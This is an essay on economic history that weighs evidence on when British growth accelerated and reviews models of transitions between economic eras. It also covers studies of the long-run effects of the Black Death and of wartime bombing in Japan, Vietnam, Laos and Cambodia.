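In the last version, the weight of land in production falls from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860, because coal replaced firewood, draught animals and human muscle, all of which needed land. England and Wales got twenty times as much energy from coal in 1850 as in 1700. With this change, productivity growth no longer differs clearly before and after 1810, because the 95% ranges (1% to 4% and 3% to 8%) overlap. In this version, reduced dependence on land accounts for much of the acceleration. That changed the rules by which the economy works, so it still counts as a discontinuity under the broader definition.

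Bouscasse and colleagues also estimate that population growth pulled wages back down very weakly, as a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, wages would take 116 years to lose half of their gain if the number of days people worked varied as some historians think, and 354 years if it was constant. If it was constant, the range of estimates includes the possibility that population growth did not respond to income. Wages could therefore stay away from their equilibrium level for centuries, even if such a level existed.

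In Gregory Clark's earlier series, which combines wages, rents and returns on capital, English productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the difference to an error that created a false drop of more than a fifth in the 1540s in the best-known version of Clark's series. Broadberry objects to Clark's figures for income per person because Clark assumes that people always worked the same number of days a year, while other evidence suggests that the working year grew much longer after the Black Death.

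### Was it only cotton and iron?

In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British growth rose from under 1% a year to 3.4% in the 1780s. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later estimated a much more gradual acceleration, with total output growing by 0.6% a year before 1780, 1.4% from 1780 to 1800, and 1.9% from 1800 to 1830. Their revision also implies that Britain was richer at the start than previously estimated, because slower growth to a known nineteenth-century level requires a higher starting level.

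Crafts and Harley are called gradualists for this reason. They also argued that rapid innovation was confined to cotton and iron, while most of the economy still consisted of small workshops with low productivity. Peter Temin disagreed, pointing out, as Pereira recounts, that Britain also exported paper, soap, woollens and other goods from supposedly backward industries. Harley and Crafts answered with a model in which those exports grow without higher productivity, because a growing population needs imported food and has to export goods to pay for it. If both accounts predict the same exports, export records can't show which is right.

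Pereira tested output directly by looking for breaks in 27 series covering 1750 to 1800, including trade, patents and totals for industry as a whole. All but four had one, whereas only the cotton and iron series should have had breaks if only those industries had changed before 1800. Annual growth in linen output rose from 1.2% to 2.4% after 1781, and growth in woollen cloth rose from 0.6% to 1.6% after 1773. Growth in iron rose from 1.7% to 8.1%.

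This supports Temin more on how widely growth changed than on how much it changed. Growth in the paper industry rose only from 1.4% to 1.7% after its break, and growth in building and malt slowed. Some of the breaks also come too near the end of the period to be informative. Sugar's 8.4% growth after 1797, for example, is based on three years of data. Faster output growth also doesn't necessarily mean better methods, since an industry can grow by hiring more people. The results are evidence against the claim that other industries stood still, but not against slow overall growth.

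### Spurts that faded

The sociologist Jack Goldstone accepts that growth was slow in the eighteenth century but draws a different conclusion from it. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), he argued that many pre-modern societies had bursts of growth in which population, living standards and technology all advanced. In *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021), he finds the same pattern in the new accounts. Holland's output per person rose by 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s while its population grew by 37%. Two centuries later, output per person was only 4.4% higher than in the 1590s.

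England's growth was just as uneven, as Broadberry's figures show:

| Period | Population growth, yearly | Growth per person, yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1350s–1400s | −1.06% | 0.76% |
| 1400s–1450s | −0.21% | 0.15% |
| 1450s–1500s | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| 1500s–1550s | 0.65% | −0.14% |
| 1550s–1600s | 0.62% | 0.19% |
| 1600s–1650s | 0.51% | −0.10% |
| 1650s–1700 | −0.04% | 0.82% |
| 1700–1750s | 0.30% | 0.19% |
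| 1750s–1800s | 0.77% | 0.44% |
| 1800s–1850s | 1.34% | 0.74% |

Nearly all the growth in output per person before 1750 came in two half-centuries when the population was falling. Goldstone calculates that without them, output per person would have risen by 12% between 1270 and 1750 instead of 135%. From 1700 to 1750 it grew by just under 0.2% a year, about the same as the average since the thirteenth century.

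Goldstone also doubts the faster growth after 1750, because it depends on a rise in farm output per person, while other estimates show a fall of about a quarter. Broadberry's team estimates that Britain produced 84 pounds of meat per person around 1800, slightly more than people in China ate in beef and pork in 2018. Records of soldiers and prisoners suggest that Britons born late in the eighteenth century grew up shorter, which would be surprising if diets had improved. Assuming a 25% fall in farm output per person lowers Goldstone's figure for growth in total output per person in the second half of the century from 0.39% to 0.20% a year.

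Broadberry (2021), in *Historical national accounting and dating the Great Divergence*, replies that even 0.20% growth in income per person would be remarkable with population growing at 0.77%, since modern growth is usually defined as population and income per person rising together. Broadberry also says that Goldstone conflates two patterns. In Italy and Spain, growth alternated with shrinking, and income per person ended up roughly where it began. In Britain and Holland, each spurt of growth led to a plateau from which the next could start. Plateaus can't have been normal everywhere, because most of the world did not grow steadily richer over the centuries.

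An economy can raise its average growth considerably by shrinking less often. If it grows by 1% in half of all years and shrinks by 0.8% in the other half, it averages 0.1% a year. If it shrinks in only a quarter of years and still grows by 1% in the rest, the average is 0.55%.

Broadberry's definition of modern growth can't distinguish a new era from another spurt. Holland met the definition in the sixteenth century, with faster growth per person than eighteenth-century Britain, and then stopped growing. Broadberry is right, though, that a plateau is different from a return to poverty.

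### What would count as a discontinuity

The gradualists' own figures contain a discontinuity in their sense of the term, a lasting rise in the growth rate of the whole economy. The growth rate of total output tripled between about 1780 and 1830, and the gradualists deny only that the rise happened within a decade or two. It was also sudden by the standard used for Hanson's eras, because it took less time than the 115 years output would have needed to double at the old rate of 0.6% a year. This standard is less useful for output per person, which takes millennia to double when it has almost no growth, so that nearly any change looks sudden.

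On Temin's side of the argument, an industrial revolution requires many industries to change their methods at about the same time, even if total output is slow to reflect it. Broadberry looks for when gains stopped being lost, and so treats the discontinuity as a long process that began after the Black Death and ended in the eighteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues emphasize the start of sustained productivity growth, around 1600.

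Goldstone's test is the strictest. Income per person must rise strongly while population is also rising, pass the highest levels of earlier societies, and keep rising. He finds this only after 1800. The test takes generations to apply, but two false starts show why the wait is necessary. Holland in the 1590s and England in 1707 had both had more than four decades of per capita growth of over 0.8% a year, and both then slowed sharply. The growth that began in the 1820s has lasted two centuries. Between 1870 and 2018, output per person in the United Kingdom rose almost sevenfold.

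## Economic models of how one era gives way to another

Economic historians can date the acceleration of British growth to within a century or two, but the date doesn't explain why it happened. In several economic models, total output changes suddenly without an equally sudden cause, such as a great invention or a new law. In some of these models only the proportions of the economy change, and in others a slow trend passes a threshold.

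### A small fast sector overtakes a large slow one

Suppose 1% of an economy grows by 10% a year and the rest by 1%. Total growth is the average of the two rates weighted by size, 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.1%. The ratio of the fast part to the slow part starts at 1 to 99 and grows by the difference between their rates, 9% a year. The two parts are equal once that ratio has grown 99-fold. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes 4.6 / 0.09, or about 51 years. Total growth is then 5.5%.

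| Year | Fast sector's share | Total growth, yearly |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 27 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 51 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 75 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 102 | 99% | 9.9% |

Both sectors grow at constant rates, yet the fast sector's share of the economy rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in 49 years. That is less than the 69 years the old economy needed to double, so the change counts as sudden. By the same arithmetic, any new sector that grows more than about seven times as fast as the old economy will make this shift within one of the old economy's doubling times.

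In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Christiano uses this argument to explain how continuous growth could produce apparent discontinuities. A small group grows faster than the rest of the world, and by the time it makes up a large part of the total, it is growing much faster than the total used to. He also applies the argument to AI. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about 5 percentage points to yearly growth once it reached a tenth of output, and about 10 points one or two years later. He still considers a "fast takeoff" (as he defines it) unlikely, partly because the automated and ordinary parts of the economy would depend on each other.

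That dependence is the main weakness of the simple sum. If the fast sector needs materials or workers from the slow one, it can't keep growing as fast while the slow one lags. And if its products become very cheap, its share of the *value* of output may hardly rise.

In this model each sector grows at its own steady rate throughout, while the total grows at a steady rate only before and after the takeover. Anyone who measured the sectors separately could see the change coming decades ahead, but only if they also knew which of many small, fast-growing sectors would keep growing. Under continuous acceleration, by contrast, growth should speed up within sectors as the economy gets larger. In Pereira's series, growth did speed up within some British industries, such as iron. A shift of weight between industries therefore can't fully explain the British case, although new methods may also have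 been overtaking old ones within each industry.

### A technique that waits until it pays

The overtaking argument takes the fast sector for granted. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, explain how such a sector could be absent for centuries and then appear without any new invention. In their model, people can produce the same good in two ways, on family farms or in factories. (If farms and factories made different goods, the factories would take over only under extra assumptions about what people want to buy.) With the numbers Hansen and Prescott chose, the two techniques are:

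- farms: output = F · K^0.1 · N^0.6 · L^0.3
- factories: output = S · K^0.4 · N^0.6

Here *K* is capital, *N* is labour and *L* is land, which is in fixed supply. *F* and *S* measure the productivity of each technique. Every 35-year period, *F* rises by 3.2%, or about 0.09% a year, and *S* rises by 51.8%, or about 1.2% a year.

At first *S* is so low that factories would lose money, so everyone farms. The farm economy is Malthusian. Because land has an exponent of 0.3, a 3.2% rise in productivity eventually supports about 11% more people at the same standard of living, which works out at population growth of 0.3% a year. The wage *w* and the cost of capital *r* stay constant. A factory becomes profitable when

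S > (r / 0.4)^0.4 · (w / 0.6)^0.6

The right-hand side is the cost of the labour and capital that a factory would need per unit of output if *S* were 1. It stays constant if wages and capital costs do, while the left-hand side keeps rising, so the inequality must eventually hold. A factory that could recover only 80% of its costs would break even about 19 years later. Total output is unaffected in those years because nobody builds a factory that loses money.

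Once factories become profitable, labour and capital move into them quickly. In the simulation, less than 1% of each remains on farms after three generations. Output per worker starts to grow, and its growth rate approaches a doubling every 35 years. Population growth also rises, peaking at a doubling per generation, and later falls. The value of land falls relative to output, as it did in the United States, where farmland fell from 88% of a year's output in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

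Hansen and Prescott call the transition "inevitable", and within their model it is, because the rules of the economy are the same before and after and the equations allow only one path. But this conclusion depends on *S* rising at a constant rate even while nobody uses factories. At that rate, the factory technique would have been about 150,000 times less productive a thousand years before the threshold than at the threshold. Factories must have been impossible then, and the model doesn't explain who was improving them. Hansen and Prescott also leave out institutions, and they accept that bad policy could hold *S* down and so delay or prevent an industrial revolution. They suggest this as a reason why England industrialized first although China may have had more useful knowledge.

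In these models, "equilibrium" means that every firm and household is making its best choice at the going prices and all markets clear. It does not mean a return to a settled pattern, and it holds in every period, including the middle of the industrial revolution. The farm economy also has a Malthusian resting point, which it leaves when factories become profitable.

Someone with only output figures would have no warning of the transition, but an engineer who could estimate a hypothetical factory's costs might predict the date fairly well. Unlike models of continuous acceleration, this one implies that growth was steady until the threshold and that population size did not affect the timing. English output per person fits this reasonably well, since it had practically no trend for the four centuries before the 1660s. The slowdown after 1707 does not fit, because in the model growth only speeds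 up once it has started.

### A resting point that disappears

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, make technology depend on people instead of letting it improve by itself. Their theory combines Kremer's feedback between people and ideas with a decision that parents make, whether to have many children or to have fewer and educate them. Three relationships do most of the work:

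- schooling: e = e(g), which is zero until *g* passes a threshold
- technology: g = g(e, L), which rises with both *e* and *L*
- population: next generation's L = n · L

Here *e* is the schooling each child gets, *g* the rate at which technology improves, *L* the population and *n* the number of children per parent. (Each person in the model has a single parent.)

The schooling rule comes from the economist Theodore Schultz. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents, so school is worth little. School becomes more valuable when methods change quickly, because what children learn from their parents goes out of date and they benefit from being able to judge new methods.

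The argument can be shown on a chart with schooling on the horizontal axis and the pace of technology on the vertical axis. One curve gives the schooling that parents choose at each pace. It runs up the vertical axis, at zero schooling, until the threshold, and then bends to the right. The other curve gives the pace that each level of schooling produces. It slopes upwards and shifts up as the population grows. The economy can be in a steady state only where the two curves meet.

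Galor and Weil specify only the general shape of these curves, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose technology improves by *g*% a year. Parents provide no schooling if *g* is 1 or less, and 5 × √(*g* − 1) years if it is higher. The rate *g* equals *a* + 0.3*e*, where *e* is years of schooling and *a* is the rate that a population of the current size would achieve with no schooling.

| *a* | Stable resting points |
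|---|---|
| 0.20 | no schooling, technology growing 0.20% a year |
| 0.64 | no schooling, 0.64% a year; or 6 years of schooling, 2.4% a year |
| 0.99 | no schooling, 0.99% a year; or 7.5 years, 3.2% a year |
| 1.01 | 7.5 years of schooling, 3.3% a year |

As population slowly grows, *a* rises from 0.20 to 0.99, and an economy that started with no schooling continues to have none. Between 0.99 and 1.01, that equilibrium disappears. Parents start to send children to school, and schooled adults improve technology faster, which makes school more worthwhile. Successive generations get about 0.5, 2, 3.9, 5.4 and 6.4 years of schooling. In England and Wales, actual schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born around 1900.

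Population growth first rises and then falls. Poor parents have to spend most of their time earning enough to eat, so higher income lets them raise more children. Above a certain income, parents spend a fixed share of their time on children, and they have fewer because educating each child takes more time. Galor and Weil call the intermediate period "Post-Malthusian" because income per person is rising but higher income still means faster population growth. They point to Western Europe between 1500 and 1820, when population growth absorbed two-thirds of the growth in output.

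This model comes closest to describing a rough equilibrium followed by a discontinuity. As long as the resting point exists, the economy returns to it after plagues and lucky harvests in the usual Malthusian way. Galor and Weil call it a "pseudo steady state" because the slow growth at that point eventually destroys it. The model also provides the kind of theory that Roodman found missing from episodic models, though only for a single episode.

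The table also implies that a shock can start a new era. With *a* at 0.64, the tipping point is 1.5 years of schooling. If some event gave one generation a year of schooling, the next would get less, and schooling would eventually fall back to zero. If it gave them two years, schooling would keep rising towards six. Galor and Weil mention that shocks could cause such an early jump but do not pursue the idea. The size of a disturbance therefore isn't enough to distinguish a shock from a discontinuity, because the same disturbance could fade at one date and transform the economy at another.

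Foresight would be harder here than in Hansen and Prescott's model. A careful observer might notice technology and population speeding up, but could hardly know the threshold before parents began to respond to it.

Both this theory and continuous acceleration predict mild acceleration during the farming era, so evidence of it would not distinguish them. They differ at the threshold, where this theory predicts that growth will rise by more than the earlier relationship between size and growth implies, and that schooling will start to climb at about the same time. Roodman's curve did underestimate growth in the nineteenth century, as this theory predicts. But faster growth without more schooling would produce the same errors, so school records matter as much as output figures for testing the theory.

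### When people wait for one another

A new way of doing things may also benefit people only if enough others adopt it. A merchant gains little by moving to a port that no other merchant uses. In such cases either the old behaviour or the new one can persist under the same conditions, and the puzzle is what makes people switch.

Morris and Yildiz (2019), in *Crises*, analyse this with a simple game. Each person can invest or not. Not investing pays zero, and investing pays

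x + A − 1

where *x* is the person's own return and *A* is the share of people who invest. If *x* is above 1, investing pays even for someone who does it alone. If *x* is below 0, it never pays. At 0.6, it pays for anyone who expects more than 40% of people to join in, so either everybody or nobody may invest. Equilibrium in this game means that each person's choice makes sense given what the others do.

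People know their own return but not how much of any change in it they share with others. Let *R* be the share of people a person believes have a lower return than they do. Suppose everyone is cautious and invests only if their return is above some cutoff. A person at the cutoff, with return x, expects a share 1 − R to invest, so investing pays them x + (1 − R) − 1, or x − R. People can therefore stay cautious only while *R* is at least as high as the return at the cutoff.

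A version of Morris and Yildiz's example shows how a large shock affects *R*. Personal luck moves each return by up to 0.05 in either direction, and there is a 60% chance of a common shock, which could be of any size. Someone whose return has risen by almost 0.05 suspects good luck and believes that about 70% of others are worse placed. Someone whose return has risen by 0.06 knows that luck alone can't explain it, so there must have been a common shock. This person can't tell whether their own luck was good or bad, so *R* falls to 50%.

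This gives two triggers. Since *R* is never above 0.7, people with a return above 0.7 will invest whatever happened before. After a large common shock, *R* is 0.5, so a return above 0.5 is enough. The outcome can depend on how the typical return rises, even if it ends at the same level. If it jumps from 0.54 to 0.60 at once, most people must switch to investing. If it rises to 0.57, and everyone sees this before it rises to 0.60, most people may go on waiting both times. Each step is only 0.03, so only the luckiest 30% or so find their own return more than 0.05 above the last known typical return and have to invest.

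The result depends on common shocks having fat tails, meaning that very large ones are much more likely than a bell curve allows, while personal luck has thin tails. Suppose instead that both follow bell curves of equal width. People would then attribute half of any surprise to personal luck. Someone with a surprise two standard deviations above normal would believe that 79% of others were worse placed, and at six standard deviations this rises to 99%. The better people's news, the more exceptional they would think they were, and the less reason they would have to expect others to be as well placed. Large shocks would then have no special effect, and if people cared enough about what others do, behaviour need not shift until *x* gets close to 1.

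Moderately thick tails aren't enough. An earlier version of the paper, Morris and Yildiz's *Crises* (2016), drew common shocks from an exponential distribution, which has thicker tails than a bell curve but not fat ones. *R* levelled off at about 0.75 and never came back down, so only the level of returns mattered. Fat tails arise naturally when people don't know how variable the common conditions are. They then also learn from a huge surprise that huge common surprises are possible, so they attribute even more of it to a shared cause.

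The 2016 version also follows the game over time, assuming that people keep doing what the majority did before unless that becomes untenable. In one simulated history, returns drift below 0.5 while nearly everyone keeps investing, until a sudden drop in returns makes them stop. Investment then stays near zero as returns recover, and resumes only when returns reach the upper threshold. A later steep fall in returns has no effect on investment because it comes in several small steps.

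An observer could tell whether a large shock would change a society's behaviour, but not when the shock would come. Under continuous acceleration, growth depends on the size of the economy, whether it reached that size in one step or ten. It would therefore be evidence for coordination if places with similar conditions behaved differently, and if behaviour switched after one large public surprise but not after an equal change in small steps.

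Morris and Yildiz have shorter events in mind, including currency crises, financial panics and revolutions. They open with Mario Draghi's promise in July 2012, as head of the European Central Bank, to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Many commentators credit that promise with ending a self-fulfilling debt crisis. The model has no growth, and its switches are reversible. To explain the start of an era, it would need something that made going back impossible or unattractive, such as the growth in population and technology in Galor and Weil's theory.

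### Several models, one history

An even simpler model can account for the escape from Malthusian conditions. Tepper and Borowiecki (2015), in *Accounting for breakout in Britain*, ask how fast a population could grow without making people poorer. In the model's basic form, this limit is the growth rate of technology divided by land's share in production. If technology improves by 0.3% a year and land's share is 0.3, the limit is 1% a year. If population growth can reach 1.5% when incomes are high enough, then whenever income rises past a certain point, population growth exceeds 1% and pushes income back down.

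If technological growth rises to 0.5% a year, the limit becomes 1.7%, which is more than the population ever grows, so the Malthusian equilibrium disappears. But at first, with population growing at 1.5%, income per person rises by only 0.5% − 0.3 × 1.5%, or 0.05% a year. Tepper and Borowiecki use this to explain how Britain's economy could change in kind so quickly while growing as slowly as Crafts and Harley estimate. They estimate that the limit rose from a Malthusian level in the late seventeenth century to above any recorded rate of population growth by the early nineteenth.

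Three different models reproduce flat living standards followed by sustained growth. Hansen and Prescott's model requires a technique that improves by itself, Galor and Weil's requires a large population and a response from parents, and Tepper and Borowiecki's requires only that technology outpace births, for whatever reason. The models also lead to different views of coal's role. Tepper and Borowiecki attribute most of the change to technology and the move out of farming and little to coal, while Bouscasse and colleagues consider coal important because it reduced the need for land.

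A good fit is weak support for any of these models, because the modellers already knew what happened. Hansen and Prescott set farm productivity to match population growth before 1800 and factory productivity to match growth after the Second World War. They also took the link between income and population growth from historical data, and they say their theory does not explain why population growth eventually falls. The results they did not build in, such as the three-generation transition and the falling value of land, are more informative, although land would lose value in any model where production stops depending on it.

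Comparisons between countries might distinguish the models better, but they raise their own problems. Tepper and Borowiecki object that if a takeoff requires a large population, it should have come to France or China before Britain. Galor and Weil can reply that culture and policy also affect the timing, and that Europe had the New World to supply grain and take in migrants. Hansen and Prescott also use institutions to explain why England was ahead of China. These explanations may be right, but they are not part of the models' equations, and adding them would make the models compatible with almost any order of industrialization.

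## What plagues and wars leave behind

Several economic models can explain the same history, and nobody can rerun it to see which is right. Plagues and wars come closer to an experiment because they hit some places much harder than others, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how well those places were doing. Researchers can compare the harder-hit places with the rest for decades afterwards. If rough equilibrium holds, the differences between them should fade.

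### Bombed cities and districts

American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities during the Second World War and killed about 300,000 people. Some cities lost half their population, counting refugees. Most other cities escaped. American planners spared Kyoto because they thought its destruction might strengthen Japanese resistance, and Sapporo was largely out of range.

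Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, followed the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. They asked whether the cities that shrank most between 1940 and 1947 grew fastest afterwards. Cities can shrink for many reasons, so they used only the part of each city's population change that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. The coefficient linking this change to later growth would be 0 if the damage was permanent and −1 if cities regained everything they had lost.

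The estimate for growth up to 1960 was −1.05. Allowing for how fast each city was growing before the war changed it to −0.76, so a city that bombing had shrunk by 20% had regained about 15 of those 20 points by 1960. By 1965 the estimate was −1.03, indicating a complete recovery. Government aid explains little of this, since it added less than one percentage point to growth of between 55% and 96% in the four worst-hit cities.

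Hiroshima and Nagasaki both returned to their pre-war growth trends, even though the atomic bombs killed more than 20% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. Returning refugees may explain the recovery of other bombed cities, since bombing killed only about 1% of residents on average in the cities that suffered casualties, but they are a weaker explanation for these two. A later paper, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004), found that bombed cities typically recovered even the particular industries they had before.

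Their explanation is that bombs do not move harbours, rivers or plains. This fits the much longer record in the first paper, which compares population density in 39 Japanese regions over 8,000 years. The regions' ranking in 1998 has a correlation of 0.83 with their ranking in 1600 and 0.71 with their ranking in 725. So the ranking mostly survived the Industrial Revolution, which completely changed Japan's growth rate and way of life. The relative size of places is therefore a poor test for discontinuities, because it can return to normal after a war and can stay much the same when the way the economy works changes.

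Living standards are a better measure. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) reports that the United States dropped at least three times as many bombs by weight on Indochina as its air force had dropped on Europe and the Pacific in the Second World War. About 70% of the ordnance dropped on Vietnam fell on a tenth of its 584 districts. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

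Commanders might have targeted places that were already poor, so Miguel and Roland used only the differences in bombing that could be predicted from a district's distance to the border between North and South Vietnam. Bombing was heaviest near that border, which foreign diplomats had placed at the 17th parallel in 1954. By their estimate, going from no bombing to the average amount raised a district's poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points, compared with a national rate of 41%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. Heavily bombed provinces still had somewhat lower consumption in the early 1990s, but their consumption grew faster over the next decade.

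The published analysis had placed districts about two degrees of latitude too far north, a problem because the method depends on distance from a line of latitude. *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”* reports that correcting the locations changed the estimates only modestly.

A comparison between districts can't detect harm that the war did to all of them. In 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in neighbouring Thailand. Miguel and Roland think Vietnam might have been much richer without the war, but call this speculative because the countries also had different institutions and policies. Likewise, the Japanese cities could all have recovered their relative positions even if the war had changed the course of the whole country.

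### Europe's population after the Black Death

The Black Death, an epidemic of bubonic plague, killed about 40% of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352. Unlike bombing, it left buildings, tools and fields intact. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) measured its effects in 165 cities that held about 60% of western Europe's urban population.

Death rates varied widely and largely by chance. Venice lost 60% of its people and Milan 15%. The plague entered Europe through Messina in Sicily and became less deadly as it spread, so cities infected two years later had death rates about 22 percentage points lower than those infected in the first month. Larger cities and those with better access to trade did not have higher death rates.

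For every 10 percentage points of mortality, a city was on average 8.7% smaller in 1400 than it would otherwise have been. By 1500 the gap was 2.8%, and by 1600 it had disappeared. The later estimates are imprecise, but Jedwab and his co-authors got a similar pattern when they used only differences in mortality due to the date or season of infection.

Cities shrank more when plague also hit neighbouring places. If a region lost 10% of its people, its cities were about 11.5% smaller in 1400, probably in part because they had also lost customers and suppliers. The regional effect may also have lasted longer, though the margin of error is very wide.

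Recovery varied widely around the average. Cities on coasts and rivers recovered fastest, as did members of the Hanseatic League, a network of northern trading towns. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a review of the wider literature, contrasts three cities. London may have made up most of its initial losses within a decade as people moved in from elsewhere. Winchester had between 5,000 and 8,000 inhabitants before the plague and 3,000 in 1377, and did not recover. Florence took centuries to regain its old size. Total urban population could therefore recover without every city regaining its former size.

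Europe as a whole had returned to its pre-plague population by about 1600, but not necessarily to its old growth path. At Hanson's farming-era growth rate of 0.077% a year, a population would grow by about 21% in 250 years, so a Europe that had only just regained its old numbers would still have been 17% below that path. The 250 years also don't measure recovery from a single epidemic, because plague kept coming back throughout the period.

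### Incomes that stayed higher

In a Malthusian economy, survivors of a plague are richer because each has more land, until the population recovers. But a smaller population also lowers incomes by shrinking markets and reducing trade and specialization. The review by Jedwab and his colleagues describes results that varied by place during the first fifty years. In northern Italy, wages and output per person rose by similar amounts. In England, wages rose much more than output per person. Both fell in Spain, which already had plenty of land and few people, so extra land helped survivors little and the damage to farming and trade mattered more.

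Over the longer run, incomes stayed higher only in parts of Europe. *The Three Horsemen of Riches*, by the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2013), offers a possible explanation. The survivors were richer and bought more goods made in towns, so towns grew, and European towns were very unhealthy. Rulers could also collect more taxes to spend on wars, and armies and merchants spread disease. Death rates stayed high enough to stop the population from recovering, which kept incomes high.

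With invented numbers, the argument looks like this:

| Income per person (before plague = 100) | Population growth, yearly | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | no change |
| 115 | 0.2% | income falls back to 100 |
| 140 | −0.1% | income rises to 150 |
| 150 | 0% | no change |
| 165 | 0.1% | income falls back to 150 |

The tipping point is an income somewhere between 115 and 140. An epidemic that raises income to 115 has no lasting effect, but a deadlier one that raises it to 140 moves the economy to a new equilibrium, with incomes 50% higher than before. Growth then stops, so this is a lasting change in level and not a singularity in Hanson's sense. It could still count as a discontinuity under the broader definition, because towns, taxes and war now limit the population in place of poverty.

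Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero (2022), in *War, pandemics, and modern economic growth in Europe*, compared this idea with seven centuries of output estimates for six countries. They let a break test choose the dates at which the trend in output per person changed. The periods that followed the Black Death differed sharply:

| Country | Period | Growth per person, yearly | Population growth, yearly |
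|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1348–1576 | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| United Kingdom | 1351–1434 | 0.21% | −0.39% |
| Italy | 1341–1412 | 0.12% | −0.42% |
| France | 1357–1555 | −0.09% | 0.21% |
| Sweden | 1363–1455 | −0.23% | −0.02% |
| Spain | 1342–1403 | −0.33% | −0.19% |

Britain and the Netherlands fit Voigtländer and Voth's account best, because they kept their gains. Italian incomes also rose, but they later fell and did not return to their post-plague level until the late nineteenth century. Spain contradicts the account, since incomes there did not return even to their pre-plague level until the late sixteenth century.

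Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero also found that most of the breaks coincided with wars or epidemics, though they warn that this does not show what caused the breaks. The coincidence is weaker than it sounds, partly because a date picked at random would have a good chance of matching a war. The major wars they mention, from the Hundred Years' War to the Second World War, cover about 35% of the years since 1337, or 44% if we include the decade after each war. The breaks they associate with the Black Death in Italy and Spain also came before the plague arrived. They fall in 1340 and 1341, and the 95% ranges for both end in 1343, four years before the plague reached Messina.

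Their claim that the Black Death was among the most persistent shocks has a similar problem. They measured persistence by a number *d*. Shocks fade quickly if *d* is 0, slowly if it is between 0 and 1, and never if it is 1 or more. In discussing the plague they cite 1.24 for Sweden and 1.07 for Spain, but their table lists these values for the decades before the plague, and 0.54 and 0.96 for the decades after it. In any case, *d* describes how long the ordinary disturbances within a period lasted, not how long the effects of the event that began the period lasted.

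The dates are more convincing for Britain, where the test found later breaks in 1628, 1708 and 1834. Two are close to the dates Crafts and Mills had chosen by eye.

The Black Death's effect on interest rates is also disputed. According to the review by Jedwab and his colleagues, the historian Stephan Epstein saw the plague as the start of a decline in rates that lasted until the eighteenth century. Paul Schmelzing, who collected thousands of interest rates going back to 1200, found that rates were already falling before the plague, which disturbed the trend only briefly.

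### Why some shocks last

Sometimes a shock has lasting effects because part of it never ended. *Collateral Damage* (Riano and Valencia Caicedo, 2024) found that heavily bombed parts of Laos were still poorer almost fifty years after the war. A one-standard-deviation increase in bombing was associated with 7.1% lower output per person. This seems to contradict the results from neighboring Vietnam, but research on Cambodia suggests a way to reconcile them.

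Bombs that land on soft ground are less likely to explode, because the soil absorbs the impact that should set off the fuse. *The aerial bombing of Cambodia and the recovery of communities* (Lenhart, Norris and Ta, 2026) combines records of 115,273 American bombing sites with a soil survey from before the bombing. Soil type was unrelated to where or how heavily the Americans bombed. The paper compares places just inside and just outside the bombed areas, separately for soft and hard soil.

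More than thirty years after the bombing, women's health on soft soil was slightly worse in bombed places than in unbombed places nearby, by about 7% of a standard deviation. On hard soil, it was slightly better in the bombed places, by about 6% of a standard deviation. Measures of village development and household income followed the same pattern. On soft soil, farmers in bombed areas cultivated less land and invested less in it. According to other fieldwork, farmers in contaminated areas use hand tools and move slowly because they fear that a plough would set off a buried bomb.

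Lenhart and colleagues explain the better results on hard soil by the age of what the bombs destroyed. A poor village may keep an outdated irrigation system for decades because it still works and replacing it would mean going without water for a while. Once bombs have destroyed it, the village can rebuild with newer methods. In their model, output per person in the long run depends on

((1 − τ) · A)^1.5

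where *A* is the productivity of the village's equipment and τ is the share of output lost to the danger of buried bombs. (The power of 1.5 reflects the fact that lower output also leaves less to invest.) Suppose new equipment is 20% more productive than the old. With no buried bombs, output ends up about 31% higher than before the war. If the danger costs 10% of output, it is still 12% higher, but if the danger costs 25%, it is about 15% lower.

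So the place where all the bombs exploded suffered a shock, while the place with buried bombs was left with worse working conditions, which would presumably improve if somebody cleared the bombs. But Vietnam also had many unexploded bombs, so they can't be the whole explanation. Government investment in heavily bombed areas may have helped there. Miguel and Roland lacked full enough data on unexploded bombs to study them separately.

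The Black Death made workers scarce, which put peasants in a stronger position. In western Europe, landlords and governments tried to hold wages down and keep peasants on the land, but these restrictions broke down over several decades. In much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually tightened serfdom instead. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson treat the Black Death as the beginning of this split. If they are right, earlier differences in the strength of landlords, peasants and towns decided which rules followed, rather than the plague itself.

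Many people blamed Europe's Jews for the plague, and mobs and authorities killed or expelled about half of the continent's Jewish communities. Cities where this happened later grew 30% more slowly each century than cities that protected their Jews, according to the review by Jedwab and his colleagues. This is only a correlation, but Jewish merchants, doctors and lenders did work that few others could do, so losing them might well have slowed a city's growth for a long time.

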